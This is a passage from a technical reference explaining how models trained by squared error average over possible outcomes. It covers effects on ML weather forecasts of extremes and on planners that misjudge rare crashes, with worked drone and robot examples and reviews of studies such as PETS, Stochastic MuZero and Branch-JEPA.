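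To test whether the loss caused the smoothing, Subich and colleagues rewrote it so that shrinking uncertain features no longer improves a forecast's score. They continued training GraphCast with the new loss for about 26 days on one graphics processor, compared with about a year to train a model of that size from scratch on similar hardware. The forecast's effective resolution, the finest scale at which it still has realistic variation, improved from 1,250 to 160 kilometres. Its predictions of tropical cyclone strength and extreme surface winds also improved. The model was the same apart from the extra training, so this is close to a controlled experiment on the loss. The new model still produces a single forecast, and its sharpness increases the error whenever it puts a storm in the wrong place.

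*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) compares ten weather models. The seven trained by squared error reproduced large weather systems faithfully but lost more small-scale variation as lead time grew. The three trained with other losses did not show this problem, and one of them, Atlas, kept its small-scale variation through day 15. The models differ in more than their losses, so the comparison is less controlled than that of Subich and colleagues, but it covers many more designs.

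Factors other than squared error can also smooth a forecast. The overview *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) reports that the length of the time step, filtering and training over several steps also affect how errors grow. Absolute error can smooth as well, because the median it favours, like the mean, may lie between the possible outcomes. *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Weather Models in Reproducing Mesoscale Tornado-Favorable Convective Environments* (2026) reports that Pangu-Weather, which was trained with absolute error, pulls extreme values towards the middle, and that this pattern is stronger in FengWu, whose loss is a form of squared error.

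### Averaging or a shortage of extremes

Smoothing lowers the peaks, so these models tend to underpredict extreme weather. But a model trained on very few extreme storms might underpredict them even without averaging, and a single forecast isn't enough to tell which cause is responsible.

*Digital Typhoon Dataset V3* (2026) reports a possible case in a related task, in which a network trained by squared error estimates a typhoon's central pressure from one satellite image. Lower pressure means a stronger storm. The average error exceeded 10 hectopascals in the most extreme cases below 920 hectopascals, and fewer than 1 per cent of the images come from storms that strong. The paper lists scarce data, regression to the mean and the limited information in a single image as possible causes, but does not attribute the error to any one of them.

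Engineers often address both causes by giving rare events more weight in the loss. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) describes HRRRCast, a regional model trained on data in which more than 90 per cent of the samples were low-intensity events. For rain and radar echoes, its loss multiplied the squared error of rare, intense events by up to 3. This increases the influence of the few extremes in the training data, but it doesn't stop the averaging. If the weight w depends on what occurred, the best prediction becomes E[w s′] / E[w], which is still an average, with the extremes counted more heavily. For the drone, counting every fall three times lowers the predicted height from 29.4 to 28.3 metres.

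Scarce training data alone doesn't explain why detail fades with lead time, because a severe storm is as rare in the training data for a one-day forecast as for a ten-day one. Growing uncertainty does explain it, although part of the fading may come from feeding averaged predictions back into the model. The retraining by Subich and colleagues also suggests that scarcity isn't the only cause, since a new loss improved forecasts of strong winds and cyclones without adding more storms to the training data.

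The most direct test is to use machine-learning models that do not average. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) evaluates two such models, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, which produce many different forecasts from the same starting conditions. It compares their forecasts of heat over land in 2022 with those of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' physics-based ensemble, which is also a set of many forecasts. It counts a temperature as a record if it exceeded every temperature measured at that place in the same month and at the same hour between 1979 and 2017.

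Between 39 and 45 per cent of the records lay above every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, depending on the lead time. For WeatherNext 2 the figure was 9 to 17 per cent, and for GenCast 11 to 21 per cent. Both models also gave better probabilities of a record at every lead time. A statistical correction of the physics-based ensemble reduced its missed records to about the level of the learned models, but it then predicted records too often. If a shortage of examples had been the main obstacle, the learned models should have done worst on records, and they didn't. The study covers one kind of extreme in one year, so it can't show whether the same holds for storms or rain.

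Wessel and colleagues also explain why earlier studies reached the opposite conclusion. Those studies mostly compared deterministic learned models with a single high-resolution run of the physics-based model. The learned model estimates the average of the possible outcomes, while the single run is one possible outcome and may overshoot. On days with record heat, the single run was above the average of the physics-based ensemble in more than 80 per cent of cases. So averaging a physics-based ensemble also mutes its extremes.

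Part of the apparent failure comes from choosing the cases after the fact, which is regression to the mean in Galton's older sense. Suppose an engineer checks the predictions only for flights in which the drone fell. The model predicted 29.4 metres every time, which is far too high for those flights but exactly the right average over all flights. Similarly, anyone who selects the days on which a record occurred will find that a correct conditional mean was too low. The selection makes a correct average look like a model error, but a forecaster who has to warn the public still needs the probability of the record, which the average alone doesn't provide.

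Studies still disagree about how well learned weather models predict extremes. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) contrasts one study that found learned models worse at record heat, cold and wind with another that found them slightly better on the most extreme 5 per cent of heat and wind events. It attributes such conflicts partly to differences in datasets, definitions of an extreme and scores.

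A shortage of data would matter most for tropical cyclones, because intense ones are rare. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested GenCast, WeatherNext 2 (also called FGN) and a third probabilistic model on 178 cyclones. The two models in operational use outperformed the European ensemble by a larger margin near cyclones than over the whole globe. Forecasting many outcomes instead of an average removed the smoothing, but the two models' storm intensities stayed close to those in ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather used to train them, even after further training on newer data.

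## How a planner misjudges a rare crash from an averaged state

A planner adds up the costs of the predicted states without allowing for rare events that the model has smoothed away. The Bellman equation computes the value of each possible next state and then averages those values. A deterministic model trained by squared error averages the states first, so the planner computes the cost of an averaged state.

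If C(s′) is the cost of the next state and m is the conditional mean, the planner needs the average cost, E[C(s′)], but it computes the cost of the average state, C(m). Huang points out in *MDN-VJEPA* that the two generally differ when the cost is nonlinear. A model with several branches doesn't remove the difference by itself, because a planner that takes only the model's mean still computes C(m).

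### Costs that change smoothly

Suppose that C is a smooth function of a single number, such as speed. Taylor's theorem expands it around the mean:

C(s′) = C(m) + C′(m)(s′ − m) + ½ C″(ξ)(s′ − m)².

C′ is the slope, C″ is the curvature, and ξ is some point between m and s′. Averaging over the possible next states removes the slope term, because s′ − m averages zero, and leaves

E[C(s′)] − C(m) = ½ E[ C″(ξ)(s′ − m)² ].

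If the curvature varies little across the outcomes, the gap is about half the curvature times the variance. *Refinements of Jensen's Inequality for Twice-Differentiable Convex Functions with Bounded Hessian* (2026) shows that the gap lies between half the smallest curvature times the variance and half the largest curvature times the variance. A cost that curves upwards therefore looks too low at the average state, and one that curves downwards looks too high.

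For example, the power a drone needs to overcome air resistance rises roughly with the cube of its airspeed. Suppose that gusts on one route make the airspeed either 8 or 12 metres per second, with equal probability. The model predicts 10, so the planner computes a power of 10³ = 1,000 in arbitrary units. The true average is (512 + 1,728)/2 = 1,120, so the planner underestimates it by 120. This gap exactly equals half the curvature at the mean (6 × 10 = 60) times the variance (4). The theorem's limits on the gap are 96 and 144.

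The planner would prefer this route to a calm one with a steady airspeed of 10.2, which takes 1,061 units of power, and the drone would use about 6 per cent more power than necessary. If the second route had been equally gusty, both estimates would have been too low by nearly the same amount and the planner would have chosen correctly. The error changes a decision only if it differs between the actions. This is one reason the mean can be enough for quadratic costs, as Huang derives in *VJEPA*.

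### Costs that jump at a boundary

Designers often represent a crash as a fixed cost K that applies once the state crosses a boundary. The cost has no finite curvature at the boundary, so the formula for smooth costs doesn't apply there. Smoothing the jump doesn't help much. For example, suppose a drone at 10 metres has a 2 per cent chance of falling to the ground, and a crash, defined as a height below 1 metre, costs 1,000. A steep S-shaped curve about half a metre wide replaces the jump.

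The cost curve is flat at the average height of 9.8 metres, so estimating the gap as half the curvature times the variance gives practically zero. The true gap is 20. The theorem's limits on the gap still hold, but at about −9,400 and +9,400 they are too wide to be useful for a cost that can only lie between 0 and 1,000.

A direct calculation is more useful. The formula below and the worked cases that follow are this reference's own calculation, with invented numbers, and not the results of a published experiment. Let m₀ be the normal outcome, m₁ the failed outcome, p the probability of failure and b the boundary. The average state is

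m = (1 − p) m₀ + p m₁ = m₀ + p (m₁ − m₀).

As p rises from 0 to 1, m moves in a straight line from m₀ to m₁. It reaches the boundary when p equals

p* = (b − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀).

The implicit threshold p* is the fraction of the way from the normal outcome to the failed one at which the crash boundary lies. If the crash probability p is below p*, the planner computes a crash cost of zero, although the expected cost is pK, where K is the cost of a crash. If p is above p*, the planner computes the full K, as though the crash were certain. The computed cost is correct only if p is 0 or 1.

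When the state consists of several numbers, the average moves along the straight line between two states, and p* is the fraction at which that line enters the failure region. The line can also leave the region. In the example of the robot that may pass an obstacle on either side, if the two routes lie 1 metre from the obstacle's centre and the obstacle extends 0.3 metres to each side, the average position is inside the obstacle whenever the probability of going right is between 0.35 and 0.65. The planner then penalizes the plan for a collision that happens on neither route.

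### A drone at 10 metres and a robot on a ledge

For the drone, the normal height is 10 metres, the failed height is 0 and the boundary is 1, so p* = (1 − 10)/(0 − 10) = 0.9. At a 2 per cent risk, the predicted height is 9.8 metres and the planner computes a crash cost of zero, but the true expected cost is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. If a safe detour costs 5 more than the direct route, the planner still chooses the direct route, and the operator loses 15 more per flight on average than it would with the detour. Even at a risk of 89 per cent, the predicted height would be 1.1 metres and the planner would make the same choice.

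A robot is on a ledge at height 0, beside a drop of 100 metres. Failure means a height below −0.5 metres, since a robot half a metre below the ledge has certainly left it. The threshold is p* = (−0.5 − 0)/(−100 − 0) = 0.005. If the risk of falling is 1 per cent, the predicted height is −1 metre, so the planner computes a crash cost of 1,000, although the expected cost is 10. If a detour costs 50, the planner takes it, which raises the expected cost by 40.

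The planner errs in opposite directions because the boundary lies near the failed outcome in one case and near the normal outcome in the other. The ledge threshold also depends on the depth of the drop. With a drop of 10 metres instead of 100, the threshold is 0.05, so the same 1 per cent risk gives a predicted height of −0.1 metres and a crash cost of zero. If either fall would wreck the robot equally, the depth should not affect the decision.

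A designer could lower the drone's threshold by raising the failure boundary. If failure meant a height below 9.9 metres, p* would be 0.01 and the planner would treat a 2 per cent crash risk as a crash. But it would also treat an ordinary flight at 9.8 metres as a crash. On the ledge, where the boundary is already close to the normal state, a half-metre error in the predicted height is enough to trigger the full penalty even when there is no risk of falling.

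A detour that costs D is worth taking if pK is greater than D, which means that p must exceed D/K. *Predictability and economic value* describes the same choice for users of weather forecasts, who can pay for protection against an event such as ice on the road or risk a larger loss. The correct cut-off depends only on the two costs, and p* doesn't depend on them at all. The planner therefore chooses wrongly for every probability between D/K and p*:

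| | Drone | Robot on the ledge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct cut-off D/K | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Implicit threshold p* | 0.9 | 0.005 |
| Wrong choices when p is | between 0.005 and 0.9 | between 0.005 and 0.05 |
| Effect | runs the risk | pays for the detour |

If the detour around the ledge cost 5 instead of 50, the correct cut-off would, by coincidence, also be 0.005, and the planner would choose correctly at every probability. Its estimate of the crash cost would still be wrong, at 1,000 instead of 10, but choosing correctly only requires ranking the options in the right order.

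### Which errors the planner acts on

The loss from a wrong choice splits into three parts. Let J(u) be the true expected cost of a plan u and Ĵ(u) the cost that the planner computes. If the planner picks û and the best plan is u*, the loss is

J(û) − J(u*) = [J(û) − Ĵ(û)] + [Ĵ(û) − Ĵ(u*)] + [Ĵ(u*) − J(u*)].

The first bracket is how much the planner underestimates the cost of the plan it picks. The middle bracket is never positive, because the planner picks the plan with the lowest computed cost. The last bracket is how much it overestimates the cost of the best plan. The sum is 20 − 5 + 0 = 15 for the drone and 0 − 950 + 990 = 40 for the robot on the ledge.

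*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) concentrates on the first bracket. It calls a plan with a low predicted cost and a bad true outcome a "hole", and places holes outside the range of the training data, where the model has to extrapolate. A planner that compares many plans tends to pick one of these because it searches for a low predicted cost. Averaging produces the same kind of underestimate within the training data. The paper suggests penalizing candidate plans that take the model away from its data, but that wouldn't reveal the drone's fall, since the records may contain thousands of similar flights.

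Suppose the planner compares 50 routes, and the fastest ones pass close to power lines. Each fast route has a small risk that the average state hides, so the planner ranks them by speed alone and picks one of the riskiest. The average error over all 50 routes could be small, so it would be a poor way to detect this mistake. The overestimates on the ledge are safer in that they lead to detours, but a planner that overestimates the risk of every route may find no acceptable plan.

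### The same fall described in other ways

Changing the unit from metres to feet doesn't change p*, because all three numbers in the formula are multiplied by the same factor. Measuring height from sea level instead of the ground doesn't change it either, because the formula uses only differences. But p* can change if the state records something that isn't a linear function of height. For example, the state could record the highest downward speed during the step, with 2 metres per second as the boundary. A drone that falls 10 metres hits the ground at about 14 metres per second if air resistance is negligible. The state could also record log(height + 1 cm), which gives more resolution near the ground, or a flag that is 1 after a crash and 0 otherwise.

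| What the state records | Normal outcome | Failed outcome | Boundary | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height in metres | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Crash flag | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Logarithm of height | 2.30 | −4.61 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Highest downward speed | 0 | 14 | 2 | 0.14 |

All four rows describe the same drone and the same fall. At a 2 per cent risk, the planner computes a crash cost of zero in all four, but at a 20 per cent risk it detects a crash only if it checks the speed. In a model with latent states, the learned encoder determines the scale, so retraining the encoder can shift p* even if the drone, the route and the cost of a crash stay the same.

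The planner can also miss the hazard no matter how likely the fault is. Suppose the drone normally flies at 10 metres, and a fault makes it either fall to the ground or shoot up to 20 metres, where it isn't allowed to fly, with equal probability. The two errors cancel, so the average height is 10 metres at any fault probability.

### Rules that ignore small probabilities on purpose

Some philosophers argue that a rational person may, or even should, ignore very small probabilities, because maximizing expected value can let a tiny chance of a vast prize outweigh everything else. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2ⁿ dollars if this takes n tosses. The expected prize is infinite, but few people would give up their savings to play a game that pays 8 dollars or less seven times out of eight.

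Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, argued that rationality doesn't require people to take outcomes of arbitrarily low probability into account. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, went further and argued that people should treat very small probabilities as zero whatever is at stake. Monton named this Nicolausian discounting after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested the idea in a 1714 letter.

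*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) lists several cut-offs below which a probability can be ignored. The naturalist Buffon used 1 in 10,000, the probability that a 56-year-old man would die within a day. The mathematician Condorcet used 1 in 144,768. Monton's figure is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks the cut-off is subjective and up to each person. Nobody chooses a planner's implicit threshold, which follows from the position of the boundary and the scale of the state. The drone's threshold of 0.9 is 9,000 times Buffon's cut-off, and the robot's threshold of 0.005 is 50 times.

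The philosophers' rules only round probabilities down, whereas an averaged state in effect rounds the probability of a crash either down to 0 or up to 1. A person who ignores probabilities below 1 in 10,000 still correctly counts a 1 per cent risk of losing 1,000 as an expected loss of 10, but the planner on the ledge counts it as a loss of 1,000.

Below the cut-off the similarity is closer, and objections to the philosophers' rules apply to the planner as well. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, gives four drawbacks of excluding improbable states from a decision:

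- The choice depends on how one describes the world. For the drone, the threshold moves from 0.9 to 0.14 when speed replaces height.
- Differences in probability stop mattering. The planner treats a 2 per cent risk and a 60 per cent risk alike, since both predicted heights are above 1 metre.
- Differences in severity stop mattering. If the crash cost rose from 1,000 to a million, the expected cost would be 20,000, and the planner would still compute zero.
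- The exclusion distorts other decisions that involve the same event. A parachute that reduces the cost of a crash from 1,000 to 100 is worth 18 per flight, but the planner wouldn't accept it at a price of 1.

Unlike averaging, the philosophers' rules for ignoring small probabilities can give different results depending on how finely outcomes are described. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, note that one can describe almost any outcome so finely that each version falls below the cut-off. Suppose the drone may come down in any of 20 gardens, each with a probability of 0.1 per cent. Someone who ignores probabilities below 1 per cent and counts the gardens separately will ignore the whole 2 per cent chance of a crash. The average height is 9.8 metres however many gardens there are.

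Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule with tail discounting, which ignores an outcome if the total probability of that outcome or anything worse is below the cut-off, so all the gardens count together. They later reject this version too, for other reasons. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* argues that any way of separating negligible outcomes from the rest leads either to the verdicts the rule was meant to avoid or to circular preferences.

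Kosonen shows that the simplest form of the rule also fails to distinguish between two options that differ only in that one has a small extra chance of a gain. The drone's planner likewise gives the same score to two routes that take equally long, even if only one has the 2 per cent risk. Philosophers can add a tie-breaker that considers the small probabilities when the scores are equal, but an engineer can't do this with an averaged height alone, because 9.8 metres could mean a 2 per cent chance of a fall or a drone that always flies 20 centimetres lower.

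### Predicting the cost directly

Averaging does no harm if the model averages the cost itself. A designer can train a second function to predict the cost c from the current state and action, again by squared error. The proof that squared error leads to the conditional mean holds for any target, so the best prediction is

E[c | s, a] = 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 20,

which is the figure that the planner needs. It compares 20 with 5 and takes the detour. The result doesn't depend on where the boundary lies or on how the state describes height. The expectation model of Wan and colleagues has this form, with one function for the average next state and a separate one for the average reward.

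A cost computed from the predicted state is zero even though 2 of every 100 recorded flights crash, because the model averages the outcomes before the planner turns them into a cost. Turning each outcome into a cost before averaging, with the same data and the same loss, gives a nonzero cost.

The designer can also train the model to predict whether a crash occurs. Minimizing squared error on the crash flag makes the model predict the crash probability, as in Bishop's exception for classification. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, gives the same result. If the model predicts q when the true probability is p, the expected cross-entropy is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). Its derivative with respect to q is zero when p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), so q = p.

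The planner then multiplies q by the crash penalty, so the operator can change that penalty without retraining anything. The planner must not apply a threshold of 0.5 to q, because that would turn the 2 per cent risk into zero, just as the crash flag's threshold did.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017) describes a network of this kind. The network is trained on short sequences cut from a robot's past trajectories, each labeled by whether a collision occurred in it. It takes the robot's state, its observation and the whole planned sequence of controls, and outputs a collision probability directly, without predicting the states in between. According to the paper, such a network can be accurate near its training data but doesn't measure its own uncertainty, so a planner that should avoid unfamiliar situations also needs an uncertainty estimate.

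Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, trained a small collision predictor on about 50,000 labels and added its output to a planner's cost, which reduced collisions from 26 to 14 per cent in a simulated arena. A margin computed from the model's predicted lidar readings reduced them to 1 per cent. The experiment didn't vary whether the outcome could branch, so it doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, but it suggests that a cost computed from the predicted state can work well when that cost changes gradually with the distance to an obstacle.

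Computing some costs from the predicted state lets designers give the planner a new destination without collecting new rewards. Wang's planner computes the distance to the goal from the last predicted state and treats risk as a separate term. This division makes sense because distance changes smoothly, while a crash is abrupt. An error of 0.2 metres in the drone's height hardly affects its distance to the customer.

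Predicting crash probability or cost directly doesn't make up for a shortage of recorded crashes or stop the network from smoothing over neighbouring inputs. If the network pools each flight near a power line with nine safe ones from elsewhere, as before, the predicted crash probability drops from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent and the predicted cost from 20 to 2. The planner then rejects a detour that costs 5, as it did with the averaged height. But this error only scales the predicted cost down, so a detour that costs 1 would still look worthwhile, whereas a predicted height of 9.8 metres gives the planner no reason to take any detour.

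A single-step cost prediction also covers only that step's costs. Suppose the crash costs 100 at once for repairs and another 900 later in lost deliveries. The predicted cost for the step is 0.02 × 100 = 2. The remaining expected cost, 0.02 × 900 = 18, has to come from the value function, but if the planner applies that function to the averaged state of 9.8 metres, the result is the value of a drone that is still flying. A separate prediction of the probability that the flight ends would supply the missing information, as would a function trained to predict the total future cost from the current state and action.

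## The view that planning needs the separate branches

If a designer knows every cost in advance, they can train a model to predict the cost directly, and the averaged state then does no harm. But costs can change after training, as when a city declares a new no-fly zone. A model that returns each possible next state with its probability still lets the planner compute the new cost. It also lets the planner prepare a different response to each outcome, which the planner cannot do if the model merges the outcomes into one state. Researchers have tested this argument by changing what a planner receives from its model and measuring how well the planner then performs.

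### Particles in place of an average

An early comparison comes from PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), a planning method for simulated robots. In 2018, planners with learned models needed little data but usually performed worse in the end than methods that learn actions by trial and error. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, attributed much of this gap to models that ignored uncertainty.

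PETS trains five networks, each on a different random resample of the recorded transitions. Each network returns a Gaussian for the next state instead of a single point. To score a sequence of actions, the planner makes 20 copies of the current state, called particles. It passes each particle through one of the networks, draws the next state from that network's Gaussian, and repeats this to the end of the sequence. It computes the total reward along each particle's path before averaging over the 20 particles, as in the Bellman equation. The robot carries out the first action of the chosen sequence and plans again.

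Chua and colleagues compared this with a procedure they called expectation, which takes less computation. It carries a single state forward, replaces it at each step with the mean of the model's prediction, and computes the reward along that path. They tested both on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, reaching with a robot arm, pushing with a robot arm, and running with a two-legged figure called the half-cheetah.

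Carrying particles forward brought only minor improvements over carrying the mean, and the choice of model mattered more. The ensemble of probabilistic networks performed best on every task except the pole, and a single deterministic network performed worst. PETS, which combines the ensemble with particles, needed 8 and 125 times less data on the half-cheetah than two leading model-free methods. But PETS differed from the deterministic method it improved on in both its model and what the planner carried forward, so most of that success isn't evidence for separate branches.

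The design of the experiment helps to explain the small difference. Each network returns one Gaussian, which Chua and colleagues considered reasonable if the randomness has a single peak, and the main tasks had no added noise, so there was little to make the particles separate. Two side experiments are more relevant, though neither had an outcome that could go two distinct ways. When the planner forced the particles back into a single Gaussian after every step, it still did well on the pole task but became unreliable on the half-cheetah. When Chua and colleagues added random noise to the robot's actions in the pole task, the ensemble generally needed to carry its uncertainty forward to perform consistently.

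### One model, two planners

A simulated navigation task in *MDN-VJEPA* does contain such an outcome. It is the strongest experiment for this view because Huang kept the trained model fixed and changed only how the planner used it.

A point robot travels from x = 0 to x = 1, starting at a height near 0. A disc of radius 0.18 blocks the middle of the way. The planner chooses one number, the steering u, between −0.55 and 0.55, which bends the route up or down. A hidden variable then bends the route a further 0.24 up or down. A robot that starts at height 0 therefore passes the disc at a height near u + 0.24 or u − 0.24, with noise of standard deviation 0.018. Each of these two branches always has a probability between about 0.32 and 0.68, and steering up makes the downward bend more likely. The cost is the length of the route, plus 8 for a collision.

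Huang trained a mixture of two Gaussians on 8,000 such routes, each recorded as 12 points. For every start, the planner compared 41 values of u. One version computed the cost of the mixture's mean route. The other drew 128 routes from the same mixture and averaged their costs. The table gives averages over five training runs and includes some planners that used other models.

| What the planner used | Collisions | Route length | True expected cost |
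|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the mixture | 55.6% | 1.197 | 5.65 |
| Whole mixture | 0.25% | 1.163 | 1.18 |
| Separately trained deterministic network | 55.9% | 1.196 | 5.67 |
| Single Gaussian | 0.00% | 1.454 | 1.45 |
| Weighted routes without noise | 6.0% | 1.162 | 1.64 |
| The simulator itself | 0.18% | 1.162 | 1.18 |

The simulator's formulas explain why the mean planner collides so often. From height 0, the best choice is to steer straight ahead. The branches then pass at 0.24 and −0.24, and both clear the disc by 0.06, more than three standard deviations of the noise. Their mean passes through the centre of the disc at height 0, so the mean planner adds the penalty of 8 and rejects the plan. The shortest route whose mean clears the disc has u ≈ 0.22. Its branches pass at 0.46 and −0.02, and the lower one, which has a probability of about 0.58, runs almost through the disc's centre. Starts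 slightly above or below 0 reduce the collision rate a little, bringing it close to the measured 55.6 per cent.

The planner thus overestimates the cost of the safe plan and underestimates the cost of the dangerous one. Raising the collision penalty doesn't help. Huang tried penalties from 2 to 16, and the mean planner collided in about 56 per cent of runs at every setting, because the computed cost of its chosen route includes no collision penalty.

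Engineers often add a safety margin around an obstacle, but a small one would also fail here. Both branches pass above the disc with the same 0.06 to spare only if u is at least 0.48, which puts the mean route at about 0.40. The margin would have to be 0.22, more than the radius of the disc, and the robot would take a long detour.

The single Gaussian leads to a detour of this kind. For the plan that goes straight ahead, the Gaussian is centred at height 0 with a standard deviation of 0.24, so halfway along it puts about 55 per cent of its probability inside the disc, where the robot almost never goes. The planner reduces this computed risk by steering away as far as it can. At the limit of u = 0.55, the real branches pass at heights 0.31 and 0.79, so neither hits the disc. These two routes have an average length of about 1.44 before noise, close to the 1.454 that Huang measured, which suggests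 that the planner usually steered to the limit or near it. Its routes were 25 per cent longer than those of the planner that used the whole mixture.

Even so, the Gaussian planner achieved about 94 per cent of the cost reduction. In this task, most of the benefit came from representing the uncertainty at all, and modelling the branches separately added the shorter route. This result depends on having room to steer, because if walls had limited the steering to 0.3, the Gaussian planner would have had no route with a low computed risk, while the mixture planner could still have gone straight ahead. The result also doesn't apply to rare hazards, to which a single Gaussian assigns almost no probability.

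The planner with weighted routes but no noise used a model in the style of Branch-JEPA, which predicts a few possible outcomes and their probabilities but no spread around each outcome. The planner calculated zero risk for a branch that passed just outside the disc, although noise could push the robot in. This probably explains its 6 per cent collision rate. Near a boundary, the planner needs the spread within each branch as well as the branches.

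The mean of a mixture represents an ideal network trained by squared error, and a real network might behave differently. Here, the separately trained deterministic network collided almost exactly as often as the mixture's mean, so the mean was a good approximation. The size of the effect is harder to generalise because Huang built the simulator so that the average of the two routes runs into the obstacle, gave the mixture as many components as there are branches, and supplied the true state instead of camera images.

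The robot also chooses its steering once and can't correct it. After the first of the 12 points, the two branches are 0.12 apart, about seven standard deviations of the noise, so a robot that measured its position there could tell which branch it was on. If it could still steer, replanning might prevent many of the collisions, though not a crash that comes without warning.

### Chance inside a search tree

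In some games the branches are part of the rules. In 2048, the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid, and after every move a new tile appears in a random empty cell. If six cells are empty, the average next board has a sixth of a tile in each.

MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learns a deterministic model and uses it to search a tree of possible moves. Antonoglou and colleagues extended it to games with chance in Stochastic MuZero, which splits each transition into two parts. A deterministic function computes the afterstate, which in the game 2048 corresponds to the board after the player's move and before the new tile appears. Another function assigns probabilities to a finite set of chance outcomes, and the model combines the afterstate with one of these outcomes to produce the next state. The program learns the set from data by compressing each observed change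 into one of a fixed number of codes.

*Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) describes the same kind of search tree for a related program. The tree alternates between decision nodes, where the program picks a move, and chance nodes, where it samples an outcome according to the predicted probabilities. The search continues separately from each sampled outcome, and the value of a move is the average over these outcomes.

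Stochastic MuZero significantly outperformed MuZero in stochastic environments, according to He (2022), and matched or exceeded earlier programs that had a perfect simulator of the game. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) gives its average score in 2048 as about 510,000 points, comparable to that of other learning programs. It played Go as well as MuZero did, so modelling chance separately did not weaken its play in a game where the moves alone determine the position.

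A similar result exists for chess. If a program treats the opponent as part of the environment, the same move can lead to many positions, even though the rules involve no chance. *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* reports that a search over the player's moves and learned codes for the opponent's replies significantly outperformed a version of MuZero trained on the same kind of recorded games.

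These results are weaker evidence about squared error than about deterministic models in general. MuZero's weakness in 2048 comes from using one state to represent all the boards that may follow. MuZero doesn't learn by comparing its predicted state with the real next state, so the averaging of boards described above can't be the cause.

*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses an example with bears to explain one way this goes wrong. The rewards here are invented for illustration. An agent can stay at home for a reward of 0.6 or go into a forest, where it is equally likely to meet a teddy bear or a real bear. Hugging the teddy earns 1, hugging the real bear earns −1, and running away earns 0. An agent that can tell the bears apart hugs the teddy and runs from the real one, so going into the forest is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and staying at home is better.

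Suppose the training records come from an agent that behaved this way. It hugged only teddies, so every record of going into the forest and then hugging ends with a reward of 1. A deterministic model that predicts reward from the starting point and the sequence of actions learns that the plan "go, then hug" is worth 1, so the planner leaves home. When the agent meets a real bear, it can replan and run, but it still earns 0.5 on average instead of 0.6. More records of the same kind wouldn't correct the error, because the agent's choice depended on whether it met a bear or a teddy, and the model's input doesn't include that.

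A model with separate branches averages over the two bears and lets the planner choose the best action for each. This argument also applies to the remedy of predicting a cost directly. A network that predicts collisions from a whole planned sequence of controls can make the same mistake if the recorded pilots changed course because of something they saw along the way. If they climbed only when a cable came into view, climbing will be correlated with cables in the records.

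However, the same paper reports that MuZero did surprisingly well in stochastic environments with its deterministic model. One reason is that its search favours actions that were common in its own past play. If fewer than half of the bears are teddies, hugging is the less common action, so the search is less likely to explore the misleading branch. Another is that chance nodes add continuations to search, so a program that keeps the branches separate looks less far ahead with the same number of simulations. In 2048, a turn with four moves and six empty cells, each of which may receive a 2 or a 4, has 48 continuations instead of 4, and two such turns have 2,304 instead of 16.

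### Mazes and simulated bodies

Keeping several predicted outcomes helps only if they are correct. Song and colleagues tested this with Branch-JEPA in mazes from OGBench, a benchmark for learning to reach goals from recorded data. One maze contains teleporters, which send an agent to a random exit. The models learned to predict where an agent could go next from each place. Song and colleagues turned these predictions into a map of links between maze cells, deleted every link that doesn't exist in the real maze, and checked whether a complete route from start to goal remained.

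In the teleporter maze, a route remained in 19.2 per cent of cases with Branch-JEPA, 3.9 per cent with a mixture density network and 3.5 per cent with a model that returned a single prediction. In an ordinary medium-sized maze, the figures were 24.7, 13.4 and 8.3 per cent. The results varied a lot between training runs (the standard deviation for the 19.2 per cent was 10.4), and even with the best model, no route remained in most cases.

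In the teleporter maze, 82 per cent of the links from the single-prediction model were real, compared with 54 per cent for Branch-JEPA and 18 per cent for the mixture network. Most of the single predictions were therefore places that the agent could reach, and the model failed because it produced too few of them. The mixture network produced more, but most were wrong, and it did little better.

Branch-JEPA probably gained from its training method, which moved only the branch closest to each recorded outcome towards that outcome, so different branches could specialise in different exits. This training doesn't by itself lead to better control. When Song and colleagues had agents carry out plans in a medium-sized maze, the mixture network succeeded in 87 per cent of cases and Branch-JEPA in 67 per cent, but they had only three training runs and call the result inconclusive.

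*WIMLE* (Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues, 2026) uses a related training method for simulated bodies with many joints. The network receives the state, the action and some random numbers. For each recorded transition, it generates several candidate outcomes from different random numbers, and training uses only the candidate closest to the recorded outcome. If a foot may either slip or hold, the records of slipping train one set of candidates and the records of holding train another, so training does not push the network to predict a half-slip.

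WIMLE solved 8 of 14 humanoid robot tasks, while two strong model-free methods solved 4 and 5. A comparison on a single task, humanoid running, comes closer to isolating the effect of the branches. Aghabozorgi and colleagues replaced their model with one that returns a single Gaussian and changed nothing else, and performance dropped significantly.

Part of the gain in that comparison may come from better weighting of the simulated data. Both versions gave less weight to transitions with high estimated uncertainty, and WIMLE's uncertainty estimates changed sensibly during training while the Gaussian model's stayed nearly flat. Aghabozorgi and colleagues used the model to generate training data for a learned controller, and they leave planning with it to future work. The result suggests that separate branches make better training data, but it is only indirect evidence about planning.

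### Rare branches and the number of samples

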